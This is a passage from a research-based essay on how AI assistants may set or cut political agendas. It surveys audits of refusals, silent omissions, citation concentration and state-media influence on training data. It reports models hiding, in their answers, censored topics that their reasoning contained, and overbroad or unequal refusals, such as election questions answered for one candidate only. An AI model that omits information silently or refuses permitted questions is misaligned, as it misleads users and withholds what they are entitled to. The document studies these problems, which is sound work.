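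Geiß's conventional queries suggest that the present situation is closer to the shared agenda. Market concentration suggests the same, since ChatGPT was by far the most used chatbot in the German study and 43% of participants used only one chatbot. Voters in Chapel Hill had nine news sources, so the other eight could dilute an odd choice by one editor, whereas an odd ranking in a dominant model would reach most users at once.

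A shared agenda could also change without notice when a company updates its model. To track such changes, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) repeated a fixed set of questions during the campaign. Kulp's *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (2025) reports that the traits models associated with the candidates shifted over time, though campaign events could explain some of the shifts.

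The main evidence for separate agendas comes from an older study, *Hey Google, What is in the News?* (Resendez, Araujo and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands every day for a week. Of these, 112 got news mainly from Google Assistant, 126 from Facebook and 114 from the website of the public broadcaster NOS. Participants listed the five most important issues in the country and the five most important in the news. The researchers then checked whether each answer was among that day's five most common, either in the whole sample or among users of the same channel.

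They expected Google Assistant users to agree less on the issues than NOS users but more than Facebook users, whose feeds are highly personalized. Instead, Google Assistant users tended to agree least, and the difference between Facebook and NOS users was not statistically significant. The predictions that trust and attention would strengthen each channel's effect also failed.

This result has at least three possible explanations. Google Assistant may have given its users different news from the other channels, or less of it. Or the people who got their news from it may already have had unusual priorities, since nobody assigned them to it at random. Resendez and colleagues did not compare the answers with what each channel had presented, so they could not tell whether any salience had passed from the channel to its users.

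The survey also took place in October 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Voice assistants of that time mostly played or read out items from news publishers and did not compose answers as today's language models do. The study is a useful model for future research, but it provides little evidence about current assistants.

Personal information does not always lead to different results either. *AP warns* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports on how four chatbots advised voters before that October's election. Two parties, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, came out on top in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user had asked. The authority tested voting advice, while Geiß measured emphasis, so both results could hold. A chatbot might discuss different issues with different voters and still recommend the same few parties.

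The most likely outcome may be a mixture, in which the issues differ between groups but are uniform within them. If an assistant responds consistently to a stated occupation, all nurses would get roughly the same agenda, and it would differ from the one fishermen get. Memory could divide the groups further, because an occupation could then affect the answer even when the user doesn't mention it.

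Separate agendas would also be much harder to study. Anyone can ask an assistant the same question from a hundred new accounts, but a personalized answer depends on a history that outsiders cannot see. The German researchers warn that users cannot control such differences and outsiders cannot check them systematically. Researchers also could not pool everyone's priorities, as McCombs and Shaw did, but would have to compare each user's later priorities with the answers that user had received.

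### Revising the theory

Scholars disagree about how much of agenda-setting theory has to change. poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026) describes a review by Frank Baumgartner, Shaun Bevan and Miklós Sebők of more than fifty years of research. They focus on method and on how computers, and now AI, let researchers classify far more text than human coders could, and they leave the classic theory largely unchanged.

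Others want to revise the basic parts of agenda-setting theory. *Revisiting Agenda-Setting Theory in the Age of AI*, a call for papers from the journal *Communication and Change*, listed conversational agents among possible new agenda-setters. In May 2026 the journal published *The agenda game*, a conceptual essay by Spiro Kiousis and three colleagues. The University of Florida's *Use of AI as an integrated entity can help achieve communication goals* (2026) summarizes the essay's argument.

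Kiousis and colleagues think AI makes it harder to identify the actor in agenda-setting. Research has usually assumed that an agenda belongs to someone, such as an editor or a candidate. An assistant's answer has no obvious owner, because a company trained the model, an operator may have instructed it and a user wrote the prompt. The researchers propose studying people and AI systems as combined entities that pursue communication goals together. They also describe AI systems as "companions of variable loyalty to human designers", so the system may not faithfully promote the human's priorities.

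The proposal fits a council press officer who uses AI to get an issue into the papers. It is a worse fit for the newcomer who asks about the election, because the newcomer has no audience or message. In that conversation, the human in the pair is also the person whose agenda might change.

Camaj and colleagues (2026) propose a broader model that separates one-way from multidirectional flows of salience. In their model, digital platforms are gatekeepers built into the structure of communication, and AI agents are participants with some autonomy. Geiß's results fit both kinds of flow. With a conventional query, the user receives issues that resemble those in the news, whereas with a personal query, the user and the chatbot produce the agenda together.

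Research on social bots, which are automated social media accounts, also supports the idea that salience can move from people to machines. *Social bots as agenda-builders* found that the public influenced the bots' agenda on eight issues, while the bots influenced the public's agenda on one. The comparison with assistants is loose because these bots posted to everyone rather than answering individual questions.

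*The Death of Policy Process Theories?* makes a more radical argument about theories of how governments choose which problems to deal with. It argues that four leading theories assume, among other things, that humans produce political information and that identifiable gatekeepers filter it. Assistants weaken both assumptions, though the second still holds in part because the company behind an assistant is easy to identify. It is much harder to find out why an assistant selected particular issues.

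Kiousis and Camaj each propose a framework, but neither framework predicts how much an assistant changes its users' priorities. Camaj and colleagues also reviewed recent agenda-setting research on social media and found that it concentrates on what users do, with comparatively little on how platforms work. A similar gap in research on assistants would leave out memory, suggested questions and daily briefings, the features that give an assistant the most control over the subject.

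## What happens when an answer leaves an issue out?

People who rely on a source that leaves an issue out tend to know less about it and consider it less important, at least while they keep using that source. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN. Research on AI assistants has mostly counted what answers omit, with much less study of how the omissions affect users.

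### Agenda-cutting and ordinary selection

Agenda-cutting means keeping an issue off an agenda, or removing it, by ignoring it or playing it down. Colistra (2018), in *Power Pressures and Pocketbook Concerns*, traces the term to a 1988 work by Wober and Gunter and describes three ways of doing it. For example, a town newspaper might not report on the buses at all, might drop the story after a week, or might keep running it at the bottom of page nineteen.

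Every newspaper and every answer leaves most things out, so leaving an issue out is not in itself agenda-cutting. Wober's list of causes includes too few staff, too little space, journalists' own prejudices and deliberate pressure. Colistra's narrower definition covers cases where someone inside or outside the newsroom tries to get a story dropped.

Sometimes there is proof that someone tried to keep an issue from getting attention. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, an aide in a British government department suggested releasing bad news the next day, when coverage of the attacks would draw attention away from it. More often the motive is open to dispute. Tani (2025), in *Trump and television divide CBS newsroom*, reports that CBS News's editor-in-chief, Bari Weiss, pulled a *60 Minutes* feature about Venezuelan men whom the Trump administration had deported to a prison in El Salvador.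 Weiss wrote in a memo that *The New York Times* and others had already covered the subject. That is an ordinary editorial reason, but viewers cannot tell from a missing broadcast whether it was the only one.

Motives are even harder to establish for an assistant, but researchers can ask it the same question many times. Suppose there are 20 relevant arguments about the street cameras and an answer has room for five. If the assistant picked five at random, any given argument would be missing from 75% of answers, so its absence from one answer would not be evidence of agenda-cutting. It would be missing from 20 answers in a row only about 0.3% of the time. Even then, the argument might be missing because it is weak or irrelevant. To support a charge of agenda-cutting, researchers therefore need to show that the argument is consistently missing and that there was reason to expect it.

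### Pressure from owners and advertisers

Colistra surveyed 612 American television reporters, about 30% of those contacted. Colistra asked about typical newsrooms so that reporters would feel free to answer. Reports of agenda-cutting correlated at +0.68 with pressure from owners and executives, +0.62 with economic pressure and only +0.12 with staff shortages. Together the three factors explained 55% of the variation.

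Reporters link dropped stories to pressure from above much more than to a lack of staff. But the same reporters rated both variables in each correlation, and a reporter who distrusts management would probably give high ratings to both the pressure and its results.

Vargo and Amazeen (2021), in *Agenda-Cutting Versus Agenda-Building*, studied whether a company that buys sponsored content then gets more news coverage, which they call agenda-building, or less. Sponsored content consists of articles that a newspaper's commercial department produces for a company in the style of news. The researchers collected about 2,700 sponsored articles that appeared in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between 2014 and 2019, and counted the news articles each week that mentioned each of 27 frequently covered companies. They used a statistical model that allowed for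 yearly patterns, such as earnings announcements, to test whether the trend in coverage changed when a sponsored article appeared.

Coverage turned downward for 14 of the 27 companies and upward for two across American online media. Within the three newspapers, it turned downward for seven and upward for three. The declines are consistent with newsrooms going easy on companies that pay them, but a company may also buy sponsored articles when it is already in the news for something bad, and coverage would then fall anyway. The apparent increase for Huawei probably reflects American restrictions on its products.

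It is also odd that the decline was more common across all online media than in the newspapers that had taken the money. Vargo and Amazeen suggest that the same companies were also buying cheaper placements elsewhere. *Limited corporate influence on social media news* gives another reason for caution. It analyses 199,273 tweets from 2021 by 295 American corporations and 16 news outlets, and finds that when companies gave a topic more attention, news outlets gave it less the next day. A company's tweets bring a newsroom no revenue, so coverage can fall after corporate publicity without any commercial pressure.

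### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested what happens when people hear news that their usual channel leaves out. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN. The 763 participants watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*).

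The researchers randomly chose 304 of them and offered $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks in September. The others got no offer. The CNN group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. In *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with the two researchers, Picot reports that they quizzed viewers on the programmes and paid only those who passed. On average, viewers answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

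The channels covered very different things that month. According to the study's word counts, quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, CNN devoted 21,244 words to President Trump's failures to protect the country and his supporters from Covid, and Fox devoted 2,086. CNN devoted 10,251 words to the severity of the disease, and Fox 709. Fox concentrated on race and protests. CNN, in turn, said much less than Fox about Trump's achievements, such as the agreements between Israel and the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Broockman and Kalla call this pattern "partisan coverage filtering".

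Three days after the payments ended, the two groups differed in what they believed and in what they thought important. Fortune (2022) reports some of the differences. The CNN group was 5 percentage points more likely to believe that people suffer from long Covid. It was 11 points less likely to say that the president should focus more on violent protesters than on the coronavirus, an agenda-setting effect. It was also 13 points less likely to expect that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won.

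Broader political attitudes moved less. Ratings of Trump on a "feeling thermometer" fell by three points, but the researchers found no effect on how people voted. Views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed. Broockman and Kalla argue that the channels do more than prime beliefs viewers already hold, because viewers learned new facts.

Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox, and their opinions had almost completely reverted. Hearing the missing information for a month apparently did not offset a regular source that continued to leave it out.

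CNN differs from Fox in its presenters and framing as well as in the issues it covers, so some of the effect may have nothing to do with omission. The participants were also willing to watch a rival channel for money, and they could have recorded Fox to watch later. Still, the main result has held up well enough for the *Journal of Politics* to publish the study in 2025 (*Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*). In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) also found some ideological moderation when they exposed people in Türkiye to online news from the other side for seven months.

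Researchers could test the effect of an omission more cleanly with an assistant. They could give two groups the same answer but remove one issue from one group's version, which is hard to do with a television channel.

### Four kinds of gap in an assistant's answer

Suppose a resident asks an assistant about the arguments for and against street cameras. The assistant could leave out privacy in four ways:

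- **Open refusal.** The assistant replies that it does not discuss local politics.
- **Silent omission.** The answer covers burglary, cost and maintenance, and never mentions privacy.
- **A shortened account.** The answer is two sentences long, although similar questions get six paragraphs, and privacy is one of many things that disappear.
- **Mention without detail.** The answer notes that "some residents have privacy concerns" and moves on, without explaining who could see the recordings or how long the council would keep them.

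An omission is obvious to the reader only when the assistant openly refuses to discuss the issue. An answer that mentions an issue without detail gives it little prominence, like a newspaper story at the bottom of page nineteen.

### Questions that are sensitive in China

Many of the audits concern Chinese politics, because China's rules require companies to restrict what their models say about it. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions to nine models, 100 times each, in Chinese and, for all but one model, in English. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused much more often than the American ones:

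| Model | Refusals in Chinese |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0% to 2.8% |

Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. The study is still useful because it also looked for gaps other than refusals. The Chinese models generally gave shorter answers even when the researchers excluded refusals. When asked about internet censorship, one model said that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and left out the Great Firewall, the system China uses to block foreign websites.

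The difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so it is unlikely that the Chinese models were simply less capable. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese text that models learn from, so a model may omit a protest even if no company intended it. But switching languages changed each model's refusal rate by less than the gap between Chinese and American models, so training text is probably not the whole explanation.

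DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which let Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compare the two in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. In early 2025 they asked the model, almost always in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. The model gave no answer on 12 of them, or 1.9%. On another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained the topic's key terms but the answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 uncontroversial topics. A researcher who counted only refusals would have missed six out of seven of these cases.

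Matching key terms is a crude test, though. It can flag an answer that discusses the topic in other words, and it passes one that names the topic but leaves out everything important about it.

More recent audits also find that refusals are only part of the problem. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested Chinese models for deflection, which means referring the user to official channels or hedging heavily without openly refusing. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared 46 models on 32 sensitive questions and 32 matched ones, and found that unequal treatment of the two sets was concentrated in Chinese models. A first attempt with only eight questions had suggested that it was also widespread among other companies' models, which shows that a small audit can mislead.

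### Omissions about political figures

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, searched for silent omissions across a wider range of countries. They used 156,486 answers from 14 models, including American, Chinese and Russian ones. The requests took the form "Tell me about" a named political figure, covered 2,371 people and were in the six official languages of the United Nations. About 3.3% of the answers were refusals.

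The researchers checked whether each answer credited the person with advancing widely accepted goals such as human rights, or accused them of harming those goals or committing serious crimes. They counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80% of models mentioned. In English, for example, GPT-4o omitted an accusation of serious crime for 9% of 310 people born in one group of developed countries.

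Models tended either to refuse or to leave information out, and few did both often. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information about them. A ranking based only on refusals would have made it look unusually open.

Claude and YandexGPT also had high omission rates, but all three models gave relatively short answers. Some of their omissions may therefore just reflect brevity, which the researchers did not control for. Companies have since replaced most of these models with newer versions.

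### Refusals about elections

Companies also make assistants refuse election questions, often as a precaution against spreading false information. These refusals can vary widely by language. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot blocked 93% of English prompts about the EU elections but only 23% of Greek ones.

Newer models are not necessarily more consistent. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote in Swiss referendums. Google's Gemini refused 98% of brief questions in German, but only 13% when the prompt gave the full context. Grok instead refused more often when the prompt was longer, with rates of 50% to 73% in French. A Swiss voter's language and the length of their prompt can therefore affect whether they get an answer.

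Refusals can also treat candidates unequally. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to estimate how favourably voters would view each candidate in the 2024 US presidential election. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from that year, gave an estimate for Donald Trump but refused to give one for Kamala Harris. The researchers suspect that such refusals came from safeguards against misleading election predictions, which in this case would have left users with an estimate for only one candidate.

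### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

Refusals are comparatively easy to find because they use stock phrases. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a simple filter flagged 158 answers in two datasets, and 154 of them were refusals. The paper's main criticism is that many bias tests score only the content of answers, so a refusal does not affect the result.

Readers can look up a claim they doubt, but when an answer leaves a claim out without saying so, they have to think of it themselves before they can look for it.

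*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) measured the difference between catching errors and noticing omissions by asking language models to correct 240 lists of words. Some lists contained two wrong words and others lacked two correct ones. One small model caught 71% of the wrong words but restored only 10% of the missing ones. A larger model found more of the missing words, but only by also proposing many that did not belong. The gap remained when the researchers used a stronger model and showed it all the candidate words. The study tested models, so its result is only suggestive about people.

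People who know a subject well notice what an answer leaves out. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers about research in their own fields, and all ten pointed out some kind of incompleteness without being prompted. They could compare the answers with what they already knew a good answer would contain, which someone who asks because they know nothing about the subject cannot do.

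A second source can help people notice what the first leaves out. After a month of watching CNN, the Fox viewers were more inclined to doubt that Fox would report on Trump's misdeeds, a modest shift of 0.20 standard deviations. Years of watching Fox had given them little reason to suspect this, because viewers cannot tell from a channel's coverage alone what it has omitted.

### Can users just ask a follow-up question?

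Users can ask an assistant for more, which they cannot do with a newspaper, and many do. But in the German study of chatbot users, most first follow-ups went deeper into the subject already under discussion. If an answer covered burglary and never mentioned privacy, a follow-up of this kind will probably produce more about burglary.

Suppose an answer leaves out privacy, 30% of residents think of it on their own, and half of those who think of it ask about it. Then 15% will get the missing argument. If the answer had mentioned privacy in a single clause, every reader would have thought of it and 50% would have asked. So a brief mention is much better than silence, provided the assistant answers the follow-up properly.

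The 15% also needed the argument least, since they had already thought of it. In the expectancy-value model, privacy has a weight of zero for someone who never thinks of it. The resident who rated the cameras +2 on security and −3 on liberty would then have an attitude of +2, which is firm support.

Users can also ask "What have you left out?" without having a particular issue in mind. This should work well if the assistant omitted an issue for lack of space. It is less likely to work if the assistant's training or its operator's instructions keep the issue out, because the same training or instructions apply to the second answer. The user also can't tell whether the second answer is complete.

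An open refusal at least prompts people to look elsewhere. A fluent answer with a gap gives them no reason to.

### What should the answer have contained?

Identifying an omission requires a baseline, a standard for what the answer should have included. The choice of baseline can determine the result, as it did when Damião and colleagues compared the same answers with polls and with the press.

Noels and colleagues used other models as their baseline. This is inexpensive and works for thousands of people at once, but it cannot detect gaps that models share. With 14 models and an 80% threshold, 12 have to mention a fact before its absence counts, so if three models leave it out, no omission is recorded for any of them. Most of the models were Western, which may also have exaggerated the omissions of the non-Western ones. The models agreed on at least one crime for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born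 figures, so the omission rates for crimes in that group are based on only nine people.

Researchers can instead build the baseline from one model they trust. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) generated 20 answers to each question with an uncensored model and kept the facts that appeared at least three times. Generating many answers matters because a single answer gives only some of the facts a model can produce. But any fact the trusted model leaves out is also missing from the baseline.

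Qiu and colleagues compared DeepSeek's answers with its own reasoning. This comparison needs no outside authority to decide what an answer should include, and when a topic appears only in the reasoning, it shows that the model had the topic available when it wrote the answer. However, such an omission is not necessarily a fault, since good writers also cut things from their drafts, and the comparison can't detect a fact missing from both the reasoning and the answer.

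Reference works are partly independent of the models, but their editors also choose what to include. *LLMpedia* (2026), which generated encyclopedia articles from a model's memory, notes that Wikipedia has a documented skew toward Western subjects and men. It also found that 43% of the subjects in its own articles were not in Wikipedia.

For a contested political question, a list of arguments compiled by experts is probably the best of these baselines, because it is based on what a reader needs to know rather than on what another text contains. But it is slow to produce, and someone has to choose the experts. Even the balanced list that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used had a slight economic tilt.

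The problem is much smaller for practical questions. Nearly everyone would agree that a voter who asks how to register needs the deadline and the official website. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common voter questions before the 2026 midterms and found many answers incomplete, even though accuracy was improving. The assistants pointed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time.

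Another option is to ask an assistant the same question about two candidates or two governments and compare the answers. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* does this with requests for flyers and poems criticizing those in power, and compares refusal rates between countries. This method doesn't require anyone to decide what a complete answer would be. A difference may still be justified, since one politician may have more scandals than another. The comparison also can't detect an issue that is missing from both answers, as when an assistant leaves privacy out of its answers about every town's cameras.

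## Do assistants and news outlets copy each other's priorities?

Assistants get much of their information about current events from news outlets, so they probably pick up some of the outlets' priorities. It is much less clear whether outlets take priorities from assistants. When one information source influences what another emphasizes, researchers call it intermedia agenda-setting, which they first studied among news outlets.

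### Who led American online news in 2015

*The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* had a reputation for setting the agenda of other American outlets. *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting* (Vargo and Guo, 2017) tested whether they still did so in 2015. It compared the two newspapers with other traditional media, partisan sites such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, and newer non-partisan sites such as BuzzFeed. The study covered 48 million articles from 2,760 websites, according to CU Boulder's *Legacy media giants give way to new and partisan outlets in agenda-setting*.

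The agendas were very similar, and influence ran in both directions. Partisan sites had the most influence overall, and the two newspapers were more likely to follow them than to lead. This varied by issue, with *The New York Times* having the most influence on coverage of health care and newer sites having more influence on coverage of social justice. Vargo and Guo also point out that other outlets can pick up an issue from a partisan site without adopting the site's opinion of it.

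In *The agenda-setting power of fake news*, Vargo, Guo and Amazeen (2018) found that fake news sites had limited power, though they and partisan sites influenced each other's choice of issues. Guo and Vargo also studied 4,708 online news sources in 67 countries and found that media in wealthier countries had more influence on other countries' international news, according to the GDELT Project's *Global Intermedia Agenda Setting*.

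Online news has changed a lot since 2015, so the same sites may not lead today. For assistants, the similarity of the outlets' agendas may matter more than which sites lead. If most outlets cover the same issues, an assistant will pick up roughly those issues whichever outlets it draws on.

### How a lagged test works

Researchers usually work out who leads by checking whose coverage changes first. Suppose the town has a news blog as well as a newspaper, and each ranks three issues by how much it writes about them:

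| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blog | crime, buses, housing | crime, buses, housing |
| Newspaper | buses, housing, crime | crime, buses, housing |

The blog's ranking in week 1 matches the newspaper's in week 2 exactly, a rank correlation of 1. The newspaper's ranking in week 1 and the blog's in week 2 have a rank correlation of −0.5, so the blog appears to lead the newspaper.

Two weeks are too few to rule out luck, so researchers use longer series and often a Granger test. For one issue, such as crime, they fit an equation like this:

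$$N_t = a + bN_{t-1} + cB_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $N_t$ is crime's share of the newspaper's stories in week $t$, $B_{t-1}$ is its share of the blog's posts the week before, and $e_t$ is the part of $N_t$ that the equation does not explain. If $c$ differs clearly from zero, the blog's past coverage helps predict the newspaper's coverage after allowing for the newspaper's own past coverage. Researchers then run the test in the other direction. *A network perspective on intermedia agenda-setting* (2020) applies this method to pairs of news sources, using the sentiment of their coverage rather than its amount, and draws an arrow wherever one source predicts another to produce a map of leaders and followers.

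The test can give a false result when both outlets are responding to the same outside event. Suppose the police release burglary figures on a Monday. The blog reports them that afternoon, and the weekly newspaper reports them in its next issue. The blog will seem to lead, although the newspaper would have run the story without it. An outlet can look influential simply because it publishes sooner, and this could explain part of Vargo and Guo's result. Vargo acknowledged the limits of their data, saying "we weren't in the newsrooms", and suggested interviewing journalists about why they chose their stories.

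### How news reaches an assistant

A model can learn about an event during training, or it can search the web while answering. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, studied these two routes separately. With web search off, they asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories. For stories from before a model's training data ended, 74% of answers showed at least partial knowledge. Accuracy dropped sharply for later stories, so the knowledge very likely came from training. Some of that knowledge may have come from Wikipedia or news agencies rather than the Canadian outlets. Of the answers that showed knowledge, 92% mentioned no source.

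Search matters more for recent events. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports. When they turned search off in a further test, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. The chatbots also relied on substantially different sources. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, so a Hindi speaker may get facts that English Wikipedia's editors selected.

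An assistant without search keeps the priorities of its training data until the company updates the model, but one with search could follow a change in the news within hours.

### Which outlets assistants cite

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations by 12 models in about 24,000 conversations with users, which took place between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations led to news outlets. Models from the same company mostly cited the same outlets, but the companies differed:

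| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited site | Reuters, 22.8% | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
| Top 20 sites | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Yang classified an outlet's political leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more on Twitter. Most citations went to outlets in the centre. Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35% of the OpenAI models' news citations. Both agencies supply stories to other outlets, so these models relied heavily on sources that already influence much of the news.

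Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared citations with the number of visits each outlet receives. The measure was the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition regulators use to assess mergers:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is outlet $i$'s share in percent. If four outlets each get 25% of visits, $H$ is 4 × 625 = 2,500. If one of them gets 70% of citations and the others 10% each, $H$ is 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, or 2.08 times as high. Carragher found the same median ratio for Gemini across 76 countries. Grok had the lowest ratio of the five systems, at 1.23. Part of the difference between citations and visits may be unavoidable, since an answer has room for only a few sources.

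The systems also agreed with each other more than the popularity of outlets would explain. Carragher calculates that two systems' rankings of outlets would correlate at about 0.26 if they shared only a tendency to follow popularity, but the median correlation was 0.65. The questions were mainly in English, so the results may not hold in other languages.

When Bridgman and Owen tested models without search, the models mostly named large national outlets that are free to read, such as CBC News, and almost never mentioned the regional papers in Calgary, Edmonton or Ottawa. If this also happens elsewhere, an issue that only a local newspaper covers is less likely to reach an assistant's users.

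None of these studies directly measures whose agenda an assistant passes on. If a user asks about the buses and the answer cites Reuters, the user chose the issue and Reuters supplied the account of it. Citations may therefore be better evidence of which facts and frames reach users than of which issues do. Geiß found that chatbots and news sites emphasized similar issues in the Norwegian campaign, which is more direct evidence, but similarity alone doesn't show which followed the other.

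Partisan sites could also influence assistants that rarely cite them. If a news agency takes up an issue because partisan sites made it prominent, an assistant can pick up the issue from the agency without citing those sites. To test this, researchers could ask an assistant the same open question every day and check whether the issues it lists change after particular outlets change their coverage.

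### Licensing and blocking

Business agreements also affect which outlets an assistant can use. In *Revealed* (2026), the British think tank IPPR reports putting 100 news queries to four AI tools. ChatGPT used *The Guardian*, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers. It never used the BBC, which has tried to keep AI companies from using its content. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5% of answers, and Perplexity used it in 36%, even though the BBC blocks the programs Perplexity uses to collect web pages (Tobitt (2026), *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*). OpenAI said it respects the BBC's choice, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*.

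Blocking can therefore remove even a country's most popular news source from an assistant's answers, if the AI company complies. The effect of licensing is harder to isolate. *The Guardian* has no paywall and also appeared in 53% of Gemini's answers, so ChatGPT might have used it often even without a licensing agreement.

Publishers usually block crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) dates the first blocks to mid-2023 and finds that about 75% of the publishers in its sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) finds that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites but only 9.1% of misinformation sites blocked at least one AI crawler completely.

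In Yang's data, about 90% to 96% of news citations with a quality rating went to high-quality outlets, depending on the company. Search systems can still choose good sources from sites that don't block their crawlers, and some publishers that block one company's crawler have agreements with another.

Blocking may have changed training data more. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, tracked state media, which they define broadly enough to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among state media pages in English web data, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The researchers attribute the steep rise after mid-2024 to independent publishers opting out of crawling. The figures depend on how one classifies outlets; with labels from 2022, the share rose from 33% to 82%. State media made up only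 0.2% to 0.6% of each English crawl.

### Writing for assistants to pick up

Some organizations now write material hoping that assistants will use it, which is called generative engine optimization. News publishers do it to win citations, and political campaigns have begun to do it too. In Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, the Democratic researcher Mike Gehrke describes a test during the 2025 New Jersey governor's race. Gehrke's team scored each campaign's website on how well it should perform in AI search. The Republican Jack Ciattarelli's site got 74 and the Democrat Mikie Sherrill's got 66.

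Despite the better score, Google's AI cited none of Ciattarelli's campaign pages when the team asked what he would do about health care. It drew instead on older material, including pages from two organizations that had endorsed Sherrill. Gehrke thinks technical features of the site were to blame and advises campaigns to make their pages easier for machines to read. But the team did not test this advice by rewriting a site and comparing the answers before and after, and it did not measure whether such answers influence voters.

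The evidence that state media affect models is stronger. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training dataset shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, which suggests that much of this text reaches models after other sites have copied it.

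The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model, on additional articles. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and general web text had weaker effects. The researchers also compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each answer was originally in, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to China in 75.3% of pairs. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. The researchers report similar results for newer models.

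The experiment with Llama 2 shows that state-scripted text can change a model's answers. The comparison of languages is less conclusive, because Chinese and English texts differ in many other ways. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintended, since the Chinese government wrote this material for human readers. They measured how favourable the answers were, not which issues they covered, so their results are better evidence of slant than of agenda-setting.

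State media can influence answers also through search. Li and colleagues gave four older models state media articles to consult when answering questions about disputed territories. The answers moved toward the claims of the country whose media the models read, especially when the articles were in English and written for foreigners. But the researchers chose the articles, so the experiment did not measure how often an assistant would find them by itself.

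In Carragher's citation data, state-controlled outlets got no more citations than their traffic would predict when questions were in English. When questions were in a country's own language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% for English questions. Russia and China account for most of the difference. State-controlled outlets got 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets of similar size.

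State-controlled outlets got almost exactly the share of citations that their traffic would predict, while the commercial outlets got only 0.61 times theirs, so that last figure seems to reflect under-citation of commercial outlets rather than favouritism toward state media. Paywalls and blocking could produce this pattern even if no government had tried to influence assistants, although Carragher did not test that explanation.

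I think deliberate propaganda networks, a narrower category than state media, can probably get false claims into some answers, but the evidence that they influence typical English answers is weak. The Norwegian Government's *Hold social media to account* cites a study that found language models repeated Russian online propaganda, some of it from AI-generated news sites, and often treated it as credible. But low-quality outlets were rare in Yang's data, and state media make up little of the English web data that models train on.

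The risk is greater in languages with little other text. State media, a category that here includes independent broadcasters, supply 17.8% of the Uyghur web data that Li and colleagues examined and 7.8% of the Belarusian. Developers can remove some of this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian text on subjects where the law suppresses opposing views, such as the war in Ukraine and LGBT rights. This filtering is also an editorial decision, because it changes which accounts of an issue the model learns.

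### Could the influence run in a loop?

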